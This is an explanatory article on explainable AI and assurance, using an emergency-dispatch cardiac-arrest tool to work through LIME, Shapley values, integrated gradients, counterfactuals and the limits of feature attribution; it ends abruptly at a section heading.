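# Explainable AI and AI assurance for human control of high-stakes systems

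## What explanation, assurance and human control mean

Explainable AI refers to methods meant to let people understand why an AI system produced an output. Assurance is the work of producing and checking grounds for confidence that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Hospitals, armed forces and emergency services have taken an interest in both, largely because their staff increasingly make decisions with software whose workings they cannot follow, yet are still expected to be in control. An explanation concerns what the system did, often in a single case, while assurance concerns whether people should rely on the system at all. An engineer can gather a good deal of evidence for assurance without understanding any single output.

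### A tool in a dispatch room

A woman calls an emergency number to say that her husband has collapsed, and the dispatcher has to work out over the phone whether his heart has stopped. If it has, she should start chest compressions at once. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, up to 25 per cent of cardiac arrests go unrecognised in the first call. To help dispatchers recognise more of them, the call centre might install software that listens to each call, estimates the risk of cardiac arrest and displays a warning when the estimate passes a threshold, while the dispatcher still decides what to send.

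This imaginary dispatch tool closely resembles a real one that Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested in a randomised trial in Copenhagen, reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. The software recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second from everything said so far. Its warning was conspicuous but blocked nothing else on the screen. A dispatcher could ignore it, or heed it and immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician on board. As Hildt (2025) points out in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the warning came without reasons, so dispatchers could not tell from the warning itself whether it was right.

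### Recommending, acting and being in control

The dispatch tool is a decision-support system, which means it informs or recommends while a person formally decides. If the software instead sends the ambulance itself, the dispatcher no longer chooses what to do on that call. She watches the system, may cancel the dispatch, and has a say in whether the centre keeps the function switched on for future calls.

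In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a presentation to prospective contractors of the US defence research agency DARPA, Gunning (2016) used the same contrast to set two test problems. In the first, software flags items in a large collection of video and text and gives its reasons, and an analyst decides which items to pursue. In the second, an operator sends autonomous vehicles on missions and reads the explanation in a review afterwards, when it can no longer change the mission but can help the operator decide which tasks to delegate next time.

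The dispatcher has meaningful control over either version of the dispatch tool only if she has enough information, time, skill and authority to change the outcome. She needs to know what the caller said and have some idea of the kinds of call on which the tool fails. In Copenhagen, dispatchers who saw a warning recognised the arrest about 20 seconds later, so an explanation that takes a minute to read is useless to them. She also needs to be able to tell when the software has misheard. The Copenhagen dispatchers were nurses and paramedics with six weeks of training in communication, prioritising calls and coaching callers through resuscitation, which are different skills. Finally, she needs the authority to overrule the warning, or cancel the ambulance, on her own judgement.

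"Human in the loop" means less than human control. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a human decision-maker who keeps the discretionary power to override the AI's recommendations. This definition requires only authority, so a dispatcher with an override button and three seconds to use it would qualify. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) argues that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, mainly because of automation bias, in which people follow a system's output when it is wrong or miss a problem because the system raised no alarm.

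Kahn also gives an example in which more human intervention makes a system less safe. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the control stick, because a crash is more likely if the pilot corrects manually than if the flight computer is left alone. Under the flight manual, the pilot must stay out of the loop but monitor the launch closely. The pilot remains responsible throughout, but the people who tested the computer and set the conditions for its use have most of the real control, which they exercise through assurance.

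### What counts as an explanation

A black box is a model whose calculation its users cannot follow, because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Hildt cites a distinction by Jenna Burrell that adds a third cause, the user's lack of technical training. A company can disclose how its model works and a hospital can train its staff, but neither step helps much with a neural network whose output depends on millions of learned numbers. Explainable AI mostly addresses this complexity, in two ways.

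One approach is to build an inherently interpretable model that is simple or structured enough for a person to follow its own calculation from input to output. The dispatch tool could be a scorecard that adds three points if the caller reports no normal breathing, two if the patient does not respond and one if the patient is over 60, and gives a warning when the total reaches five. A dispatcher could redo the sum in her head and see how the tool reached its result, even if she disagreed with the scoring.

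The other way is to keep the black box and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate procedure produces after training. The procedure might delete words from the transcript, measure how much the risk estimate changes, and display "not breathing" at +0.31 and "gurgling" at +0.22. This kind of explanation is called a feature attribution, and it gives each input a number for its share in the output. It may not match what the network computed, and how closely it does is called its faithfulness.

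*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that post-hoc explanation is flawed by definition. If an explanation matched the model completely, it would be the model in readable form, and there would have been no black box to explain. The paper concludes that every post-hoc explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This seems slightly too strong. "Without the words 'not breathing' there would have been no warning" can be a true statement about one call without reproducing the whole network. But somebody has to check that it is true, and the fact that it sounds sensible to a dispatcher doesn't show that it is.

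The first systems with explanation facilities did not have this problem. MYCIN, a medical program built at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on infections by applying hand-written if-then rules. It printed the same rules as explanations, so they were faithful by construction. Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce a consultation in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. The program asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, the doctor types WHY, and the program prints the rule it is trying to apply. Tests have already shown a rod-shaped organism with certain staining and oxygen properties; if the patient also caught it outside hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on the program's scale) that it belongs to a particular family of bacteria. When the doctor types HOW next to any established fact, the program prints the rule that established it or notes that the doctor supplied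 it.

In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, MYCIN's developers trace the system's explanations to a debugging command that displayed the current rule in program code. Translating the rule into English made it useful to physicians, who are morally and legally responsible for acting on the advice and so have to understand it. Physicians seem to have agreed, since a later survey of 200 of them found that good explanations were the most important requirement for such a system. The developers also admit that the rules did not contain the medical reasons why a conclusion followed from its premises, so a user who did not already know the medicine could read a faithful explanation and still be unable to judge it.

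Machine learning systems had no rules like those MYCIN could print. DARPA responded with a research programme that shaped much of today's explainable AI and popularised an existing abbreviation, XAI. The agency briefed bidders in August 2016, and the research ran from 2017 to 2021, according to *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). Gunning's original slides proposed three approaches: change deep learning so that it learns explainable features, build more interpretable models, or infer an explainable model from any black box. Afroogh and colleagues argue that in practice the programme made post-hoc methods mainstream and left interpretable models as an afterthought.

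The slides also set out how to score an explanation. Evaluators were to measure whether users found it clear, could predict the system's behaviour, did their task better and trusted the system appropriately. Identifying and correcting the system's errors was marked as extra credit, which is odd given its importance to human control.

### Who is asking

DARPA focused on end users, but other people want different things from an explanation. Afroogh and colleagues complain that researchers use the single label XAI for incompatible aims, such as winning users' trust, helping developers debug and satisfying regulators. These needs differ widely in the dispatch room.

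The dispatcher, as the operator, wants to know whether this warning is right and has seconds to find out. Her shift commander must decide whether to keep using the tool tonight, with half the ambulances already out, and for that decision the tool's pattern of failures matters more than the reasons for any one warning. A developer wants to find faults that can be repaired. The Copenhagen system, for example, used a Danish language model and had difficulty with accents, dialects and callers who spoke other languages, so a developer would want to see which misheard words caused errors. An investigator examining a death needs a record of what the software computed and what the screen showed at the time, because if the model has been updated since, a new explanation would describe the wrong version. The patient's family, as the people affected by the decision, want to know why no ambulance came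 and whether they have grounds for complaint.

One display will not serve all five. Highlighted words might suit the dispatcher and be nearly worthless to the investigator.

### What assurance adds

Assurance comes from safety engineering, where the builders of railways, aircraft and chemical plants had to justify running them before an accident could show whether they were safe. Its best-known product is the assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. A safety case is an assurance case about safety.

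Engineers split the underlying work into verification and validation. Verification asks whether the builders made the system to its specification. If the specification for the dispatch tool requires a warning within one second of the estimate passing the threshold, and detection of at least 80 per cent of arrests in a set of recorded calls, a test team can verify both without visiting a dispatch room. Validation asks whether the system is fit for its use: whether, in this centre and with these callers, patients get help that they would not otherwise have had. (Usage varies outside engineering. Afroogh and colleagues call it "verification" when experts check predictions against real-world outcomes, which an engineer would mostly file under validation.)

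The Copenhagen trial shows that a model can perform well without significantly improving its users' performance. The model detected 85.0 per cent of cardiac arrests in live calls, about what its developers had reason to expect from the 84.1 per cent it detected in recordings. Yet dispatchers who saw its warnings did not recognise significantly more arrests than those who did not. A specification that covered only the model would have missed both this result and the downtime, which meant that the model processed only about three-quarters of the calls during the trial.

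Evidence of either kind holds only for certain operating conditions, the range of places, inputs, users and tasks for which somebody has assured the system. Results from Danish-speaking callers and medically trained dispatchers are weak evidence of how a system would perform in a Glasgow centre whose staff have no medical training. The operating conditions include the staff because they affect whether the outcome is safe, so if the dispatcher is a safeguard, there should also be evidence of how well she performs that role. LASR's *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), from a British AI security programme, similarly argues that human oversight of military systems should be one part of a broader assurance approach that also includes continuous testing and resilient design.

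### Following and overriding

That evidence has to be about what the dispatcher does. Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is the behaviour of following or overriding its output, and the two can easily differ. A dispatcher may distrust the tool and still follow it because she has no time to do anything else. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found only 22 studies that met its criteria for measuring appropriate reliance objectively. Twenty of them used novices, so they provide little evidence about dispatchers and other professionals.

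Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs, and automation bias is a common cause. Under-reliance means rejecting correct outputs, sometimes because they come from a machine, which is called algorithm aversion. Schoeffer and colleagues sort every decision by whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it. Suppose the dispatch tool classifies 1,000 calls about collapsed people as cardiac arrest or no cardiac arrest, and is right in 900. The dispatcher catches 40 of its 100 errors but wrongly overrides 60 of its 900 correct outputs.

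| | Dispatcher follows | Dispatcher overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right (900 calls) | 840 right decisions | 60 wrong decisions |
| Tool wrong (100 calls) | 60 wrong decisions | 40 right decisions |

She ends with 840 + 40 = 880 right decisions. Had she accepted everything, she would have had 900. In general,

final accuracy = tool's accuracy + correct overrides − wrong overrides,

which here is 90% + 4% − 6% = 88%.

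Overriding a tool improves results only if the person overrides more wrong outputs than right ones. This dispatcher overrides 40 per cent of the wrong outputs and under 7 per cent of the right ones, so she is six times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. But right outputs are nine times as common, so she would need a ratio above nine to improve on the tool. The more accurate the tool, the harder it is for the person checking it to improve on it. If it were right 99 per cent of the time, she would need a ratio above 99.

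We can tell very little about how well she decides from how often she overrides the system. In the example, she rejects 100 outputs. She would have scored 1,000 if those had been exactly the 100 errors, and 800 if they had all been correct outputs. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example with a wider range. If an AI is right 66.7 per cent of the time and people follow it 66.7 per cent of the time, their own accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3 to 100 per cent.

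Real people can do worse than the imaginary dispatcher. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right in 75 per cent of trials. They overrode right advice in 20.8 per cent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 per cent, which left them with an accuracy of about 64 per cent, well below the AI alone. They rejected 39 per cent of the wrong advice and 28 per cent of the right advice, a ratio of 1.4, when they needed a ratio above 3 to beat the AI alone. The study tested car pricing and excluded professional dealers, so the size of the gap may not carry over to experts such as dispatchers.

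The same calculation shows how an explanation can look helpful when it is merely persuasive. Suppose a display makes the dispatcher override both correct and incorrect outputs half as often. She now catches 20 errors instead of 40 and wrongly overrides 30 correct outputs instead of 60, so her score rises from 880 to 890 even though she is a worse safeguard against errors. For this reason, Schoeffer and colleagues warn against judging any such aid by accuracy alone.

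Accuracy also treats all mistakes as equal, which no dispatcher would. If the 40 errors she caught were all arrests that the tool had missed, and overriding the 60 correct outputs only led to some needless ambulance trips, then 880 is a far better result than 900. If the reverse was true, 880 is much worse than it looks. Accuracy is even less informative across all emergency calls, because arrests are rare. Copenhagen's model processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were confirmed arrests of the kind it was meant to detect. Software that never gave a warning would have been right on more than 99 per cent of those calls.

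## How post-hoc explanations are calculated and what mathematics says about them

A dispatcher who sees "not breathing" next to a score of +0.31 cannot tell which of several possible procedures produced the number. These procedures can give different scores for the same call, and what she can conclude about the model depends on which one the supplier chose.

The arithmetic is easier to follow for a simplified dispatch tool with only two inputs: whether the caller reports abnormal breathing and whether the patient is over 70. The tool gives a warning when it estimates the risk of cardiac arrest to be above 25 per cent. Suppose a supplier has two candidate models for it.

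| Signs present | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| Abnormal breathing only | 30% | 40% |
| Age over 70 only | 20% | 30% |
| Both | 60% | 60% |

A call comes in about a 78-year-old with abnormal breathing. Both models estimate the risk at 60 per cent and give a warning.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). A complicated model may behave simply near a single case, so LIME approximates it there with a simple model. LIME works on any model because it only needs to run the model and record the output.

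To explain a warning based on a transcript, LIME makes many altered copies of the transcript by deleting words at random. It runs the black box on every copy and gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few words, that reproduces the black box's outputs as well as possible, with errors on nearby copies counting for more. The fit minimises

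$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where *f* is the black box, *g* the simple model, *x* the original call, *z* an altered copy and *D* the distance between the two. The user chooses σ, which sets the width of the neighbourhood. The word weights in *g* are the explanation.

The choice of σ matters even for Model 1, where only four versions of the call exist. If all four count equally, the best fit gives breathing 30 points and age 20. If each altered sign makes a version count a third as much, the fit gives 35 and 25. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the fitted weights approach 40 and 30. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a poor choice of neighbourhood can capture noise, and that LIME's weights need not add up to the change in the prediction. In the second case they add up to 60, although the two signs together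 raise the risk by only 50.

For a long transcript, LIME can try only a sample of the possible copies, so two runs on the same call can differ. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the weighting to make LIME fairly robust to this. But *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that rerunning LIME changed its explanations at least as much as converting numerical inputs into five or more bands (ages into decades, for example). Comparing two single runs therefore could not have revealed the conversion's effect.

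LIME can still expose gross faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on test cases. The explanation for one post gave high weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. A developer who saw this would know not to trust the 94 per cent figure.

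The same paper describes two ways LIME can fail. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, no list of present and absent image patches can explain the label. If the model curves sharply within the neighbourhood, there may be no weighted sum that fits it, though LIME can estimate how good the fit is and display the estimate. *The Query Channel* (2026) uses information theory to show that even where a simple and correct explanation exists, the outputs on altered copies may carry too little information to recover it.

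### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Here the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the rise in risk from 10 to 60. The calculation starts with neither sign, adds the signs one at a time, and credits each with the rise in risk when it is added. The credit depends on the order, so each sign's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders.

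In Model 1, adding breathing first raises the risk from 10 to 30, a contribution of 20. Adding age then raises it from 30 to 60, a contribution of 30. In the reverse order, age contributes 10 by raising the risk from 10 to 20, and breathing contributes 40 by raising it from 20 to 60. The average contributions are 30 for breathing and 20 for age, which add up to the full rise of 50.

For any number of inputs, the formula is

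$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here φᵢ is the share of input *i*, *F* is the set of all inputs and |*F*| is their number. *S* is any group of inputs without *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the inputs in *S* are present. The term in square brackets is the change in output when *i* joins the group. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, it is always one half.

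Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP on this formula in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. Local accuracy means that the shares and the starting value add up to the output. Missingness means that an absent input gets zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, its share does not fall. LIME with its usual settings breaks local accuracy or consistency, but Lundberg and Lee also found weights for the copies that make LIME's fit return exactly the Shapley values. The copy with every input and the copy with none get infinite weight, which forces the fit to match their outputs, 60 and 10.

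The uniqueness proof shows that Shapley values are the only way of dividing the output that has those properties, not that they are the correct explanation. None of the properties concerns what would happen if somebody corrected one input.

The number of groups in the formula doubles with each added input, from 1,024 for ten inputs to more than a billion for thirty, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. The calculation also needs a definition of "absent", since most models cannot run with a blank. Software usually fills the gap with values from other cases. The interventional version draws these values from all cases, regardless of the known inputs, and may run the model on combinations that were not in its training data, such as an age of 78 combined with being late for school. The conditional version draws only from cases that match the known inputs. It can give credit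 to an input the model does not use, because that input is correlated with one the model does use. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent of one another.

### When the breathing report is wrong

Model 2 has the same Shapley values as Model 1. Breathing adds 30 whether it comes first (10 to 40) or second (30 to 60), and age adds 20 either way. The dispatcher would see the same warning, the same 60 per cent and the same explanation from both.

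Now she hears somebody in the background say that the man was only coughing and is breathing normally. She wants to know whether the warning still stands. Seeing "+30" next to the breathing report, she would naturally subtract 30 from 60, which leaves 30, still above the threshold of 25.

| Mistaken input | Risk by subtraction | Risk in Model 1 | Risk in Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing report | 30% | 20% | 30% |
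| Age | 40% | 30% | 40% |

Subtraction works for Model 2, which just adds up its inputs. In Model 1, the risk falls to 20 per cent and the warning disappears, because that model adds an extra 20 points only when both signs occur together. The Shapley calculation splits these points equally between the signs, but correcting either sign removes all 20.

A third model could give 10 for neither sign, 80 for breathing alone, 70 for age alone and 60 for both. Its Shapley values would again be 30 for breathing and 20 for age, yet correcting the breathing report would raise the risk from 60 to 70. A sensible developer would reject such a model, but could not recognise it from these Shapley values.

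Shapley values leave more of a model's behavior undetermined as the number of inputs grows. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this by counting equations and unknowns. Once the output is known, the Shapley values for *d* inputs give *d* equations about the model's average outputs for different groups of inputs, and 2ᵈ − 1 of those averages are unknown. Two inputs give two equations for three unknowns, and ten inputs give ten equations for 1,023.

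When an operator asks "what if this input is mistaken?", the tool should therefore answer by rerunning the model with that input corrected. With the breathing report corrected, it would display "20%, no warning". The cut-down tool needs two extra runs, one for each input that might be mistaken. The Shapley values of 30 and 20 are correct, but they give each input's average contribution to the rise in risk over all orders of arrival, which doesn't answer the operator's question.

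### Gradients and heat maps

Software with access to a neural network's internals can calculate the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. This is quick and needs no altered copies of the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out its main flaw in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. In their example, a network has one input, and its output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. When the input is 2, the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, even though changing it to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

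Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the gradient along the whole way from a baseline to the actual case. A baseline is a reference input that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. The attribution to input *i* is

$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where *F* is the network, *x* the actual input, *x′* the baseline and α a number that runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The fraction is the gradient for input *i* at that point on the straight line between them. The integral averages it over the line, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the distance that input *i* has moved. In practice software replaces the integral with a sum, and 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5 per cent of it.

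The method can be applied to Model 1 if breathing (*b*) and age (*a*) can each take any value from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The risk is then 10 + 20*b* + 10*a* + 20*ab*. Along the line, the gradient for breathing rises evenly from 20 to 40, averaging 30, and the gradient for age rises evenly from 10 to 30, averaging 20. These averages equal the Shapley values, so the dispatcher's subtraction would be wrong in the same way.

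In other cases the two methods disagree. Suppose a network outputs the smaller of its two inputs, the baseline is 0 for both, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley calculation gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either result somewhat subjective, but they argue from axioms that integrated gradients is the natural choice among methods that follow a path from the baseline. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the claims that these axioms single out integrated gradients. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then provided sets of axioms that do.

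For an image, each pixel is an input, and the software colours the pixels by their attributions to make a heat map. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The attributions clustered on a few spots that looked like lesions, positive round the edges and negative inside, which suggested to them that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. LIME makes a coarser map by greying out whole patches of the picture. Either map shows which parts of the image the network's score comes from, but a doctor still has to guess what the network detected there. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address the network's logic or the interactions between inputs.

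### The choice of baseline

For every Shapley value so far, the baseline was a person under 70 who was breathing normally. A different baseline gives different values for the same call and the same model, as these figures for Model 1 show.

| Baseline | Risk at baseline | Breathing | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 70, breathing normally | 10% | +30 | +20 |
| Over 70, breathing normally | 20% | +40 | 0 |
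| An even mix of the two | 15% | +35 | +10 |

All three rows are correct. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes that changing the baseline changes the question, and that an "important" variable may be the one that differs most from the baseline. Age gets a zero in the second row because the patient and the baseline are both over 70, not because the model ignores age.

That row also happens to work for the dispatcher's question. The baseline differs from the patient only in the breathing report, so the whole difference of 40 is due to that report, and 60 − 40 gives the right risk of 20. An attribution can be safe to subtract if someone chose the baseline for that purpose and the dispatcher knows it.

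Choosing a baseline is harder for images. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) points out that integrated gradients gives more weight to inputs far from the baseline, because it multiplies each input's average gradient by its distance from the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets a score of zero, however much the network relies on it. This could mislead a radiologist, since air that has escaped around a collapsed lung looks dark on an X-ray. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gets a score near zero from the network, but they acknowledge that a black image and an image of random noise would both qualify. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) finds that no rigorous theory defines the best baseline for an arbitrary input.

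One common response is to average over many baselines, usually drawn from the training data. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews several methods of this kind and credits averaging with more stable explanations. The drawback is that an average can be wrong for each individual comparison, as in the last row of the table, where 35 and 10 are the averages of the two rows above and match neither. Sarpong and Commey instead recommend that researchers report the baseline and the other assumptions with every ranking or heat map, and offer a ten-item checklist for doing so. In the dispatch room, a label such as "compared with a patient over 70 who is breathing normally" would be a first step.

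### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed using such explanations for automated decisions. In its example, a bank refused a loan to an applicant who earned £30,000 but would have approved it if they had earned £45,000. The applicant learns something useful without having to understand the model.

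To find a counterfactual, software keeps the model fixed and searches for an altered case *c* that solves

$$\arg\min_{c}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(c)-y\bigr)^2+d(x,c)$$

where *x* is the actual case, *f* the model, *y* the output that the person wanted and *d* the distance between the actual and the altered case. The search raises λ until the model's output for *c* is close enough to *y*.

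A counterfactual explanation depends heavily on how the developer measures distance between inputs. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race. For one student with a slightly above-average prediction, they searched for the smallest change that would have made it exactly average. With ordinary distance, the search cut the grade average from 3.1 to 1.5 and left the exam score almost unchanged. For another student, it produced an impossible grade average of −1.6. Grade averages cover a much narrower range than exam scores, so a drastic change in them counted as a small one. When the researchers scaled each input by how widely it varies in the data, the first student's grade average stayed at 3.1 and the exam score fell from 39 to 34.

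The scaled search also changed the race of both Black students in the sample to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the ways the output depends on the input.

Counterfactuals can distinguish the two dispatch models that have the same Shapley values. For Model 1, the explanation would be "without the report of abnormal breathing, there would have been no warning". For Model 2, either sign is enough for a warning, so the counterfactual has to change both signs. A dispatcher who doubts the breathing report can immediately see whether the warning depends on it.

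Wachter and colleagues intended this sort of use, because they wanted people to be able to check their data for errors. Their search treats the inputs as independent. That works for a misheard word, which changes nothing else about the patient. It works much less well for asking what the tool would estimate if the patient really began to breathe normally, because his colour, his responses and the caller's words would probably change too.

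Most software also falls short of the definition. If a search finds the smallest change that alters the decision, every smaller change leaves the decision the same. Günther and colleagues point out that practical algorithms search locally and return some nearby case with a different result, so a smaller change might also alter the decision. A developer can check every combination of two yes-or-no inputs, but not every possible change to a whole transcript.

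### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that pairs of models with the same Shapley values and different behaviour are widespread, not limited to examples with hand-picked numbers. Their paper, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, appeared in PNAS in 2024.

The paper considers a user who wants to know how a model behaves when one input moves within a small range around its present value. The user must choose between two possible behaviours, for example that the output rises with the input or that it falls, using only the attribution. The paper scores the user by sensitivity and specificity, as for a diagnostic test. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of not reporting it when the first is present. Each is calculated for the model with that behaviour on which the user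 does worst. Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on each, a total of 1. According to the theorem, no way of reading the attribution can guarantee a higher total.

The result rests on assumptions about the method, the data and the model:

- The method is complete and linear. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output at the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a plain sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each attribution depends only on that input's own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.
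- The input can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the small range that the user is asking about.
- The model comes from a family rich enough to contain both behaviours inside the range, combined with simple piecewise linear shapes outside it. Neural networks of moderate size qualify.

An example with one input shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the dispatch tool considers only the longest pause between breaths, which is 10 seconds for this patient and 3 seconds at the baseline. The risk is 60 per cent at 10 seconds and 10 per cent at 3. By completeness, the pause must get an attribution of 50, the difference between the two risks. These figures fit a model in which the risk climbs steadily past 10 seconds, but also one in which it peaks at 8 seconds and is falling at 10. The attribution is 50 in both, so the dispatcher cannot tell from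 it whether a slightly longer pause would raise or lower the risk. With many inputs, the proof similarly changes the model far from the patient's data until the attribution reaches any chosen number, while keeping the model's behaviour near that data the same.

A positive attribution therefore does not imply that increasing the input increases the output, and an attribution of zero does not imply that the model is insensitive to the input, although attributions are commonly read in both ways. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit. That conclusion may be true, but it doesn't follow from the Shapley values.

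The theorem limits how much a user can infer from a method that satisfies both completeness and linearity. Other papers sometimes misdescribe it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), for example, summarises it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, although SHAP has both.

The proof concerns the worst case, and networks trained on real data may never take the shapes it requires. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theory leaves this open, but two of their other results show that the problem isn't confined to contrived examples, at least for questions about small changes to one input. They calculated the average case for a family of very simple curves and found that the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They also trained networks on eight standard datasets, where SHAP and integrated gradients came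 close to random guessing on nearly every task. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, though not on images.

The theorem still allows several ways to learn how a model behaves. Attributions recover a linear model's behaviour exactly, and the gradient describes the effect of a vanishingly small change in the input. In other cases, the user can run the model repeatedly and observe how its output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this would take for a network that might be reacting to a watermark covering ten pixels of an X-ray. About 20,000 would be enough to detect, with more than 90 per cent probability and no false alarms, whether a 5 per cent change in those pixels can move the output by more than 1 per cent. The calculation assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number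 of inputs that vary together.

Günther and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument that also covers explanations outside the theorem. They call an explanation informative if learning it reduces the complexity, by a standard measure from learning theory, of the set of models that could have produced the output. Gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. SHAP becomes informative if the tree must be shallow, and gradients become informative if the function's slopes must be limited and change slowly. A supplier could therefore make an explanation more informative by also guaranteeing how smooth the model is, or the range of similar calls over which the explanation stays roughly the same.

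### Asking a narrower question

In response to these failures, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that an explanation is a statistic, a short summary of a complicated object, and is useful only when people know which question it answers. Counterfactuals answer a clear question, "what would need to change to get a different prediction?" Most feature attributions do not. They are supposed to show which inputs are important, but the methods give such different results that they cannot all be measuring the same thing. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise advise users to define the task first and then look for a method that solves it.

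A method that fails the dispatcher can therefore still serve someone who states a narrower question in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that sets insurance premiums from a customer's credit record. If the insurer has to break a premium down into parts that add up to the total, it needs completeness, which Shapley values or integrated gradients provide once the insurer has fixed a baseline. The customer cannot rely on the same breakdown as advice on how to get a lower premium.

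Some narrow questions, such as which input matters most to a model, can have no stable answer. Caraker and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can accurately reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. Two equally good models can use correlated inputs in opposite proportions, and chance in training decides which one the developer gets. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent showed unstable rankings.

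"Not breathing" and "gurgling" often occur in the same call, so they could easily swap places in the ranking of attributions when the supplier retrains the dispatch tool, even if its warnings stay the same. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the attributions over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the inputs are interchangeable. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) scores groups of inputs rather than single inputs. A display built that way might give one score to everything the caller said about breathing, and the dispatcher probably can't use more detail than that.

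## Tests of whether an explanation matches the model

An explanation can address a well-chosen question and still be wrong about the model. Researchers can't compare a post-hoc explanation of a large network with the true explanation, because nobody has it. Instead, they work out what must be true if the explanation is faithful, then check whether it is. These tests are run on the model and don't need human subjects.

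### Randomising the weights

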